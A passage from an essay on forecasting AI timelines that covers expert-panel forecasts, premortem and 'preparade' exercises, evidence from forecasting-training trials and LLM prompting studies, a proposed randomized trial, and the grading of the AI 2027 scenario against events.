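In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what would happen if AI progress turned out to be slow or rapid. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. The median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.

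A forecaster calculates overall risk by multiplying the risk in each scenario by the scenario's probability and adding the results. The rapid scenario contributes 0.23 × 10% = 2.3 percentage points for the first of the two experts above and almost nothing for the second. Using the panel's 23% as a probability would treat the two experts as if they agreed.

Economists, AI professionals and superforecasters made similar conditional forecasts in 2026 about GDP growth, productivity, employment and inequality. In all of these exercises, people assume fast progress and predict its effects. A preparade is more useful for correcting a forecast date, because people look for what caused the fast progress.

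### Asking for obstacles but not for accelerators

The panel has also made something close to a shock list, but for a long time it covered only things that could slow AI progress or adoption. In the first survey, Murphy and colleagues asked what the main cognitive limitations of AI were and which would remain by 2030. They grouped the answers into seven limitations, including shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory. In the second survey, they asked about barriers to adoption and listed eight, including regulation, cost and unreliability. In the following surveys, panelists forecast how many of their colleagues would consider each item a serious limitation, or a significant cause of slow adoption, by the end of 2030.

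That makes fifteen reasons for slower progress or adoption. None of the first three surveys collected a list of things that might speed AI up. Panelists could still mention such things when explaining their forecasts, and Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations for arguments on both sides. But panelists could explain a forecast they had already chosen without searching for reasons it might be wrong.

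Nobody compared panelists who answered the question about limitations with others who didn't, so its effect on the forecasts is unknown. The effect may have been small, because the question came last in the first survey's list, after the forecasts of progress. A simple test would be to ask half the panel what could slow progress and the other half what could speed it up, before the next question about dates.

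The eighth survey, in April and May 2026, was more balanced. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both which factors would enable AGI by 2040 and which would block it. The institute's summary includes this question but not the answers. Even with the answers, calculating the factors' effect on a date would require a probability and a size for each one.

The panel's method also limits what its data can show about very early arrival. In the first three surveys, when Murphy and colleagues asked for a range, they usually asked for 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. They fitted curves to fill in the rest, and warn that the results may be less reliable in the tails. If a forecaster did a preparade and moved only their 10% quantile, their answers for those quantiles would not show the change. The 2022 tournament did ask for 5% and 95% quantiles on its main AI date.

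The scoring rule gives panelists a reason to estimate the 25% quantile carefully. The penalty is 0.25 points for each year the event happens after the forecast date and 0.75 points for each year it happens before. Someone who gives 2039 therefore loses 2.25 points if the event happens in 2048 and 6.75 if it happens in 2030. The rule is proper, so panelists can't improve their expected score by naming a date earlier than the 25% quantile they actually believe.

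### Reading the panel's AGI dates

The eighth survey also produced the AGI forecast in the introduction, an 80% chance before 2100 and a median of 2050 if it happens. The overall median, which includes the chance that it doesn't happen, is later and can be roughly estimated from the panel's other quantiles. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance must reach 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the panel's conditional 50% and 75% quantiles, 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation gives about 2057.

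| Chance of arrival | Date if it happens before 2100 | Overall date |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2039 | About 2042 |
| 50% | 2050 | About 2057 |
| 75% | 2065 | Well after 2065 |

The early end moves by three years and the median by seven. For the overall probability to reach 75%, the conditional probability must reach almost 94%, which is too far beyond the last quantile to calculate with any confidence.

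These dates are for when a majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists, which could be later than when AGI arrives. The vote provides a way to settle the question, but an expert who expects AGI in 2040 and five years of argument before a majority agrees should answer 2045.

Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047. In the 2022 tournament, their median for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. The comparison is rough because the milestones and participants differed, but superforecasters no longer seem to expect much later dates than experts do.

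A question the institute asked twice gives a better measure of change. In mid-2025 and again in the eighth survey, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is comparable to credit cards, level 8 to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters changed their rating by no more than one level. No exercise came between the two surveys, so these changes roughly reflect the effect of nine months of news. A test of a preparade over a similar period would need a comparison group to separate the effect of the exercise from that of the news.

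### A superforecaster's two-sided premortem

The panelist Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the panel's first report, gives the clearest example of one of the four methods. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains how he answered two questions. He asked himself whether, if he turned out to be wrong, he would have been too optimistic or not optimistic enough, and why.

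One forecaster predicted that driverless cars would make 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, with the share roughly doubling each year. He imagined that this could prove too low if regulators were relaxed and Tesla turned many existing cars into robotaxis at once, or too high if an accident led to a political backlash. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027.

At that rate of growth, one flat year would cut his 2030 figure to about 8.7%, and one extra doubling would raise it to 34.6%. Both change the figure by a factor of two, but the extra doubling adds twice as many percentage points as the flat year removes.

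His other question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Only one had been solved when the panel answered. Mayland imagined that his forecast had been too low because problems that are very hard for people turned out to be easier for AI, and then that it had been too high because he had believed the hype. He thought the first mistake more likely, partly because the head of Google DeepMind had said the company might be about a year and a half from solving one of the problems. He gave a 40% chance by the end of 2030 and 80% by the end of 2040.

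Mayland's premortem included an acceleration each time, and he ended up below the panel on cars and well above it on mathematics. So considering both faster and slower progress didn't simply push him towards forecasting faster progress. But he didn't publish a forecast from before the exercise, so nobody can tell how much it changed his forecasts. His reading of the evidence may have influenced them more than the premortem did.

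### The Millennium Prize forecast

The panel's median expert and median superforecaster both gave about a 20% chance by the end of 2030, half of Mayland's figure. The experts' median for 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of them gave less than 30% and another quarter gave more than 81%.

AI solved two of the problems within about a year of the panel's first published results. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on the problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports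 that the proof is 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof-checking programs accepted it.

The panel's question may still take years to resolve. It depends on a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) comments on the Riemann announcement, but the institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mayland says seven years passed between publication and the award for the one earlier solution. If the question requires an award and the institute takes as long again, the answer for 2030 could be "no" even though the mathematics is finished.

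Some panelists may have given low probabilities because of these rules rather than doubts about AI. For example, someone who thought an official decision would take two years was in effect estimating the probability of a solution by the end of 2028.

If the answer for 2030 is "yes", the median expert's 20.4% will get a Brier score of 0.63 and Mayland's 40% will get 0.36. This large difference is weak evidence about who forecasts better, because events with a 20% chance still happen one time in five. Someone who initially found the two probabilities equally credible should favour Mayland's by only two to one after a "yes". A second solution adds little evidence, because both solutions came from the same rapid improvement in AI mathematics.

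The forecasting site Metaculus had a similar but stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires that AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result. In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, the median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. Only 17 people had made forecasts. Metaculus lets users list "key factors" that might influence a forecast, which is close to a shock list without probabilities or sizes, but nobody had added any to this question.

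### Other early results

Several of the panel's other forecasts already look too low.

| Question | Median expert's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | At least 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

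The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the programming result came soon after the survey closed in December 2025. The median expert had not expected a score of 33% until the end of 2030. But a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 14% would have meant solving about two, so the forecast missed by about three problems. The FrontierMath result, from Todd's comparison, is more convincing because that test has hundreds of problems and the panel's question leaves out the hardest group.

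The forecast of task length helps explain what went wrong. When the survey opened on 20 April, AI could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. The forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December implied a doubling about every seven months, which matches the 2019–2025 trend. At the faster pace since 2024, task length would have reached almost 8 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a new Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. A reversal test might have exposed the problem with relying on the longer-term trend. Forecasters who preferred that trend could have asked whether they would still have preferred it if recent progress had been slower than the longer-term trend instead of faster.

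The panel may also have underestimated how soon governments would restrict AI. In the survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it suggests that delays, too, can come sooner than forecasters expect.

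Checking the panel this early makes it look more pessimistic about AI progress than it may be. For a forecast about whether something will happen by 2030, a "yes" can arrive in 2026, but nobody can confirm a "no" until the deadline. Suppose the panel gives ten independent events a 20% chance each by 2030, and two happen in the first year while the rest never do. The panel would be perfectly calibrated, but a check after one year would find two forecasts that were too low and none that were too high. Similarly, the best score on a test can pass a forecast early, but nobody can confirm that it fell short until the deadline.

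Questions about a particular year are fairer, because errors in both directions show up at the same time. For driverless cars in 2027, for example, the median expert forecast a share of 7.3%, which would require about 27-fold growth from 0.27% in late 2024. Mayland's forecast of 2.2% would require about 8-fold growth. If Mayland's forecast is closer to the outcome, the experts will have expected too much progress on at least one question.

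## Testing whether these exercises make forecasts more accurate

Forecasters can easily see whether a premortem or a shock list has changed a forecast, but they need outcomes, usually many of them, to tell whether the new forecast is better. In early 2026, for example, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Neither date has arrived, so nobody can score the change yet.

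### When a higher probability pays off

In the running example, the premortem and preparade raised the forecaster's probability of AI arriving by mid-2028 from 10% to 14%. Suppose the forecaster rounds this up to 15%. Compared with staying at 10%, this improves the log score by ln(0.15 / 0.10) = 0.405 if AI arrives by then and worsens it by ln(0.90 / 0.85) = 0.057 if it doesn't.

The possible gain is seven times the possible loss, but the loss is much more likely. If the true chance of arrival is *p*, the change improves the expected score only when 0.405*p* is greater than 0.057(1 − *p*), so *p* must exceed about 12.4%. With the Brier score the threshold is 12.5%, halfway between the two forecasts. An exercise can therefore move a forecast in the right direction and still make it worse. If the true chance is 12%, the original 10% was too low, but 15% is further off.

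A single outcome is weak evidence of which forecast was better. Even if 15% is exactly right, the average gain is only 0.012 per question, while each result is either +0.405 or −0.057. A forecaster who made the same correct change on independent questions would need about 1,400 of them for an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement. Trials address this by having many people answer many questions.

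### The Good Judgment Project's first year

The best field evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. Five university teams competed to predict world events. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, also ran experiments on its own forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes these experiments.

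In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups. A third received no training, a third received scenario training and a third received probability training. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. Within each third, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see others' forecasts, and some worked in teams. Another 653 people traded in prediction markets, which the researchers analysed separately. During the year, 85 questions closed.

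Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against letting the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence.

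People with scenario training were more accurate than people with none, and people with probability training were more accurate still. The table averages scores across the three ways of working. These Brier scores add up the error on every possible outcome, so they run from 0 to 2, and answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Training | Forecasts in a question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
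|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Scenario training improved scores by about 9% in the first week and hardly at all later. Perhaps imagining different futures helps most before there is much news to go on, which would be encouraging for forecasting AI timelines. But these are raw scores, and people chose which questions to answer, which may explain part of the pattern.

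Scenario training also did worse than looking up how often similar events happen. For someone with an hour to spare, the lookup seems to be a better use of the time than imagining how this event might unfold.

Training can't prevent a bad score when something unlikely happens. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as time passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse (1.44) than untrained people working alone (1.31), equivalent to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%. The trained teams may well have had the better method and been unlucky. Similarly, if AI arrived early, the forecasters who had given that the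 highest probability would look best, whatever their reasons.

### Which parts of the training helped

In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied the training over four years. Each year's training took no more than an hour. They put the overall gain in accuracy at 6 to 11%, although their figure for the second year is 12%. They combined scenario training with the other kind after the first year, so only the first-year results show the effect of scenario training alone.

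As described, the scenario training sounds quite close to a premortem combined with a preparade. Participants learned to consider plausible best and worst cases, challenge their assumptions, and then give a 95% interval for the outcome. Because they learned all of this together, the trial can't show how much considering the best and worst cases contributed.

In this analysis, scenario training improved first-year scores by 11% and probability training by 10%, with no significant difference between them. Mellers and colleagues had found that probability training worked better. Chang and colleagues included only 384 people, all of whom had attempted more than 30 questions. This cut-off was applied after random assignment, and trained forecasters attempted fewer questions than untrained ones, so it may have removed different sorts of people from each group. The larger analysis by Mellers and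 colleagues is therefore the safer guide to which training worked better.

By the fourth year the training covered ten principles, and when explaining a forecast, trained forecasters could tick the ones they had used. One principle was to consider "wildcards, accidents, and black swans", which is roughly what forecasters do when they make a shock list.

| Principle | Explanations that used it | Average standardised Brier score (lower is better) |
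|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Wildcards | 400 | 0.40 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Any of the ten | 4,627 | 0.42 |

Using comparison classes (sets of similar past events) was the only principle associated with significantly better accuracy. Wildcards made no detectable difference (p = 0.598), and considering other perspectives was associated with worse forecasts.

However, these principles were not randomly assigned. People may think of wildcards when a question is already strange, and look for other perspectives when they are stuck. They may also find past events easiest to use on questions with a good historical record. The results are a reason to check a list of shocks against history, but they don't show that listing shocks is useless.

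### From three months to many years

The tournament's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and the longest for 418. The example forecaster's median is five years away, about 18 times that average. Several things that helped forecasters in the tournament are scarce over a period that long.

The most obvious difference between tournament questions and AI timelines is in their comparison classes. A forecaster can count deadly incidents at sea over many four-month periods, but AI has never become able to do every remote job, and people disagree about which past technologies are similar enough to count. Tournament forecasters also saw their scores and could learn from them, whereas someone who forecasts AGI in 2040 will get no score for that date until AGI arrives or the date passes.

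They could also correct themselves as news came in. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. In two of the four years, Chang and colleagues found that part of training's benefit came from people returning to the same question more often. Mellers and colleagues found that training still helped after they accounted for how often people updated, so frequent updating can't fully explain the benefit.

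Forecasts of 100% were least reliable early on. They were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of a question's life, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. A timeline forecast for the 2030s is still in its first fifth, so it may contain more overconfidence for a premortem and preparade to correct than the tournament forecasts did. That possibility is untested, but it is a reason to run the experiment.

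### The same exercises as prompts for language models

Language models can forecast too, and researchers can easily give one model dozens of instructions. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using 100 questions and four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A second study tested longer prompts and added two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

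Their "premortem" prompt combined a premortem and a preparade. They told the model to imagine that a year had passed and the event had definitely happened, and to explain what led to it. The model then did the same for a world where the event had definitely not happened. Several other prompts resemble the remaining exercises. Here the Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and a negative change is an improvement.

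| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Premortem, both outcomes | −0.008 | No |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 | No |
| Imagine different scenarios | −0.007 | No |
| Simulated debate | −0.003 | No |
| Different scenarios plus premortem | +0.004 | No |
| Revise the odds for two or three related events | +0.023 | Yes, worse |

The last prompt, written by superforecasters, most resembles a shock list. Its steps were to list a few events that would make the outcome more or less likely, give new odds if each one happened, and then give a final answer. It was the only prompt in the second study with a significant effect in the main analysis, and it made forecasts less accurate.

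The premortem showed no significant effect, but the reported statistics imply a 95% range from about a 9% improvement to a 1% deterioration, so a benefit as large as that of human training is still possible. The questions also suited the exercise badly. The prompt described a world one year on, but the questions all closed in December 2024, within weeks of the date of the question set. One was whether a French weather station would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December, which offers little material for a story.

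Results with newer models are similar. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested prompting models to consider a mixture of scenarios and, separately, to provide a structured set of similar studies. Neither prompt consistently improved accuracy across models. *ReasonLab* (2026), which tested multiple-choice questions instead of forecasts, suggests a reason. Many popular prompts seem to work only by getting a model to reason before it answers, so they don't help models that already do. Similarly, human forecasters who routinely consider both sides might gain little from a preparade.

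In another 2026 experiment, *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues tested whether a model can name the cruxes of its forecasts in advance. They define a crux as a question that the model answers differently across repeated forecasts and whose answer could change the conclusion. For 15 Metaculus events, they used 11 prompts, including a two-sided premortem, to ask for the cruxes beforehand, then compared the answers with the disagreements that appeared in about 30 separate forecasts of each event.

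When similar cruxes were grouped, 40% of the groups contained both predicted and actual ones, compared with the 71% expected if the labels were shuffled at random. The model that named the cruxes didn't have the news that the forecasts drew on, which could explain some of the gap. But the result was similar for 59 basketball games, where the model had all the same reports (13%, against 39% with shuffled labels).

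Reber and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and they pooled the answers from all their prompts, so their results can't show whether premortems improve forecasts. The results do suggest that people could check a premortem by comparing the reasons it produced with the points on which several independent forecasters later disagree. If the two lists hardly overlap, the premortem probably produced reasons that sound important but don't drive the forecasts.

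### A trial for AI forecasts

None of these trials tested forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone, so the evidence for timelines is all indirect. Researchers running a direct trial can't wait for the milestone, but they can use AI questions that close within 6 to 18 months. Epoch AI's analysis of a 2025 survey shows that researchers can score a set of such questions soon after the year ends.

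1. Everyone forecasts the same 20 questions, on subjects such as test scores, company revenue, computing power and new laws.
2. A week later, the organisers randomly assign each person to one of four groups, or arms. All four write for 20 minutes.
3. The premortem arm explains why AI progress was surprisingly slow, and the preparade arm why it was surprisingly fast. A third arm spends ten minutes on each. The fourth does neutral writing, such as describing how the organisers will measure each result.
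4. Everyone answers the original questions again, in the original order.
5. Once every question has closed, the organisers compare the arms' scores, counting each person in the arm they started in. They also report how far each arm moved its forecasts.

The neutral arm matters because a second attempt at a question can be better than the first even without an exercise. It is also important to wait until every question has closed, because early results mostly reveal forecasts that were too low.

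All four arms forecast the same events, so the result could depend on how fast AI happens to progress during the trial. If progress is faster than expected, the preparade arm could score best just because it predicted more of it. The premortem arm could score best if progress is slower than expected. Adding participants wouldn't fix this, so the organisers would have to repeat the trial with new questions in other years.

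Organisers can also check whether the preparade improved accuracy only by pushing forecasts in a direction that happened to be right. Suppose it raises forecasts of test scores by an average of five points. The organisers add five points to every forecast in the neutral arm and score the adjusted forecasts. If these are as accurate as the preparade arm's forecasts, the exercise contributed nothing beyond a general push upwards. If the preparade arm's forecasts are still more accurate, its members probably learned which forecasts to change.

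A test of these exercises is more useful if forecasts may be too high on some questions and too low on others. In the 2025 survey, forecasters expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, and the actual top score was 81%. But the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. An exercise that only raised everyone's forecasts would have made the revenue forecasts more accurate and the SWE-bench forecasts less accurate.

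### How many forecasters it would take

The number of people a test needs depends on the size of the effect, *d*, measured in standard deviations of people's scores. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal arms at the usual 5% significance level requires 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*², or about 16 / *d*², people per arm. Detecting an effect of 0.5 takes 64 people per arm, and detecting an effect of 0.2 takes 400. With four arms, the totals are 256 and 1,600.

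The tournament gives some idea of which is more realistic. Mellers and colleagues' comparison of scenario training with no training implies an effect of about 0.2. The figures in Chang and colleagues imply about 0.5, possibly because people who answer more questions have less noisy average scores. A trial could therefore gain as much from asking more questions as from recruiting more people. But twenty minutes of writing will probably have a smaller effect than a 45-minute course, so even 0.2 may be optimistic.

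Real panels of AI forecasters are mostly too small for this.

| Group | People | Per arm, with four arms | Smallest effect it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 pilot | 18 | 4 or 5 | About 2 |
| 2022 persuasion tournament | 169 | 42 | 0.62 |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | 339 | 85 | 0.43 |
| AI Impacts' 2023 survey | 2,778 | 694 | 0.15 |

Only the survey of AI researchers is large enough to detect an effect of 0.2, and its respondents would have to answer a much longer questionnaire twice. Testing whether the two exercises work differently together than separately takes twice as many people per arm to detect an effect of the same size.

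Adjusting for the forecasts people made before the exercise can greatly reduce the required sample. If scores before and after have a correlation of *r*, the adjustment multiplies the sample by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.9, the 400 people per arm become 76, or 304 in total, which the expert panel could just about supply. The correlation might well be that high, because everyone answers the same questions twice. But people like to be consistent with what they have already written, which could shrink the effect the trial is meant to detect.

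### Scoring a scenario before its ending

*AI 2027* illustrates another way to get an early result. It describes AI progress through 2027 with specific dates and numbers, so its authors could start comparing it with events within months. They estimate how fast actual progress is relative to the scenario, then adjust their forecast to match.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded 15 of its scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

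The scenario came out in April 2025 and had AI taking over coding at the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, which gives a date of late 2027.

The date for the takeover of coding depends on how the graders combine their results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged within categories first, which gave 58–66%. Taking the median of the individual predictions gives 84%. Using 84% instead of 58% moves the date 11 months earlier, from April 2028 to May 2027.

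By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at roughly 70–90%. The group had also dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, so the new figure doesn't necessarily mean that AI had sped up.

Some of the grades depend on what the authors now think they predicted. For the length of coding tasks, actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in a graph they had published with an error in it. The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research was especially low. One of the graders explained on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up. Someone who saw only the grade could conclude that the speed-up had grown slowly.

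Much of a scenario also can't be measured in terms of pace. The authors had put the leading AI company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February they thought the real gap was zero to two months. In August they judged that China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described. The 70–90% figure doesn't account for either error. An outside grader can at least remove the temptation to grade generously. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, whose creator has no connection with the authors, gives each prediction one of six statuses, such as "ahead" or "behind", and lists the evidence against it.

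Even a perfect grade for pace would be little evidence that the authors' probabilities were accurate. A scenario is one path, and Kokotajlo's median when he published it was a year later than the date in the story. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace could therefore be close to what he expected. A steady pace is also a poor assumption for a story in which AI speeds up its own development. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group itself expects progress to look exponential for some time, then faster than exponential as the automated coder gets close.

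Adding probabilities fixes part of this. Suppose that in the example forecaster's early story, AI completes month-long software projects unaided by the end of 2027. The forecaster thinks this is 80% likely if AI is going to reach the milestone by mid-2028, and 40% likely otherwise. With a 10% chance of reaching the milestone by then, the overall probability that AI completes such projects by the end of 2027 is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44%, which the forecaster can grade with a proper scoring rule in January 2028. If AI does complete them, the chance of reaching the milestone by mid-2028 rises from 10% to 18%. If not, it falls to about 4%.

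Twenty such questions, half of them from the late story, would give the forecaster a score within a year or so. To learn whether writing the stories helped, the forecaster would also need to have answered the same questions beforehand.
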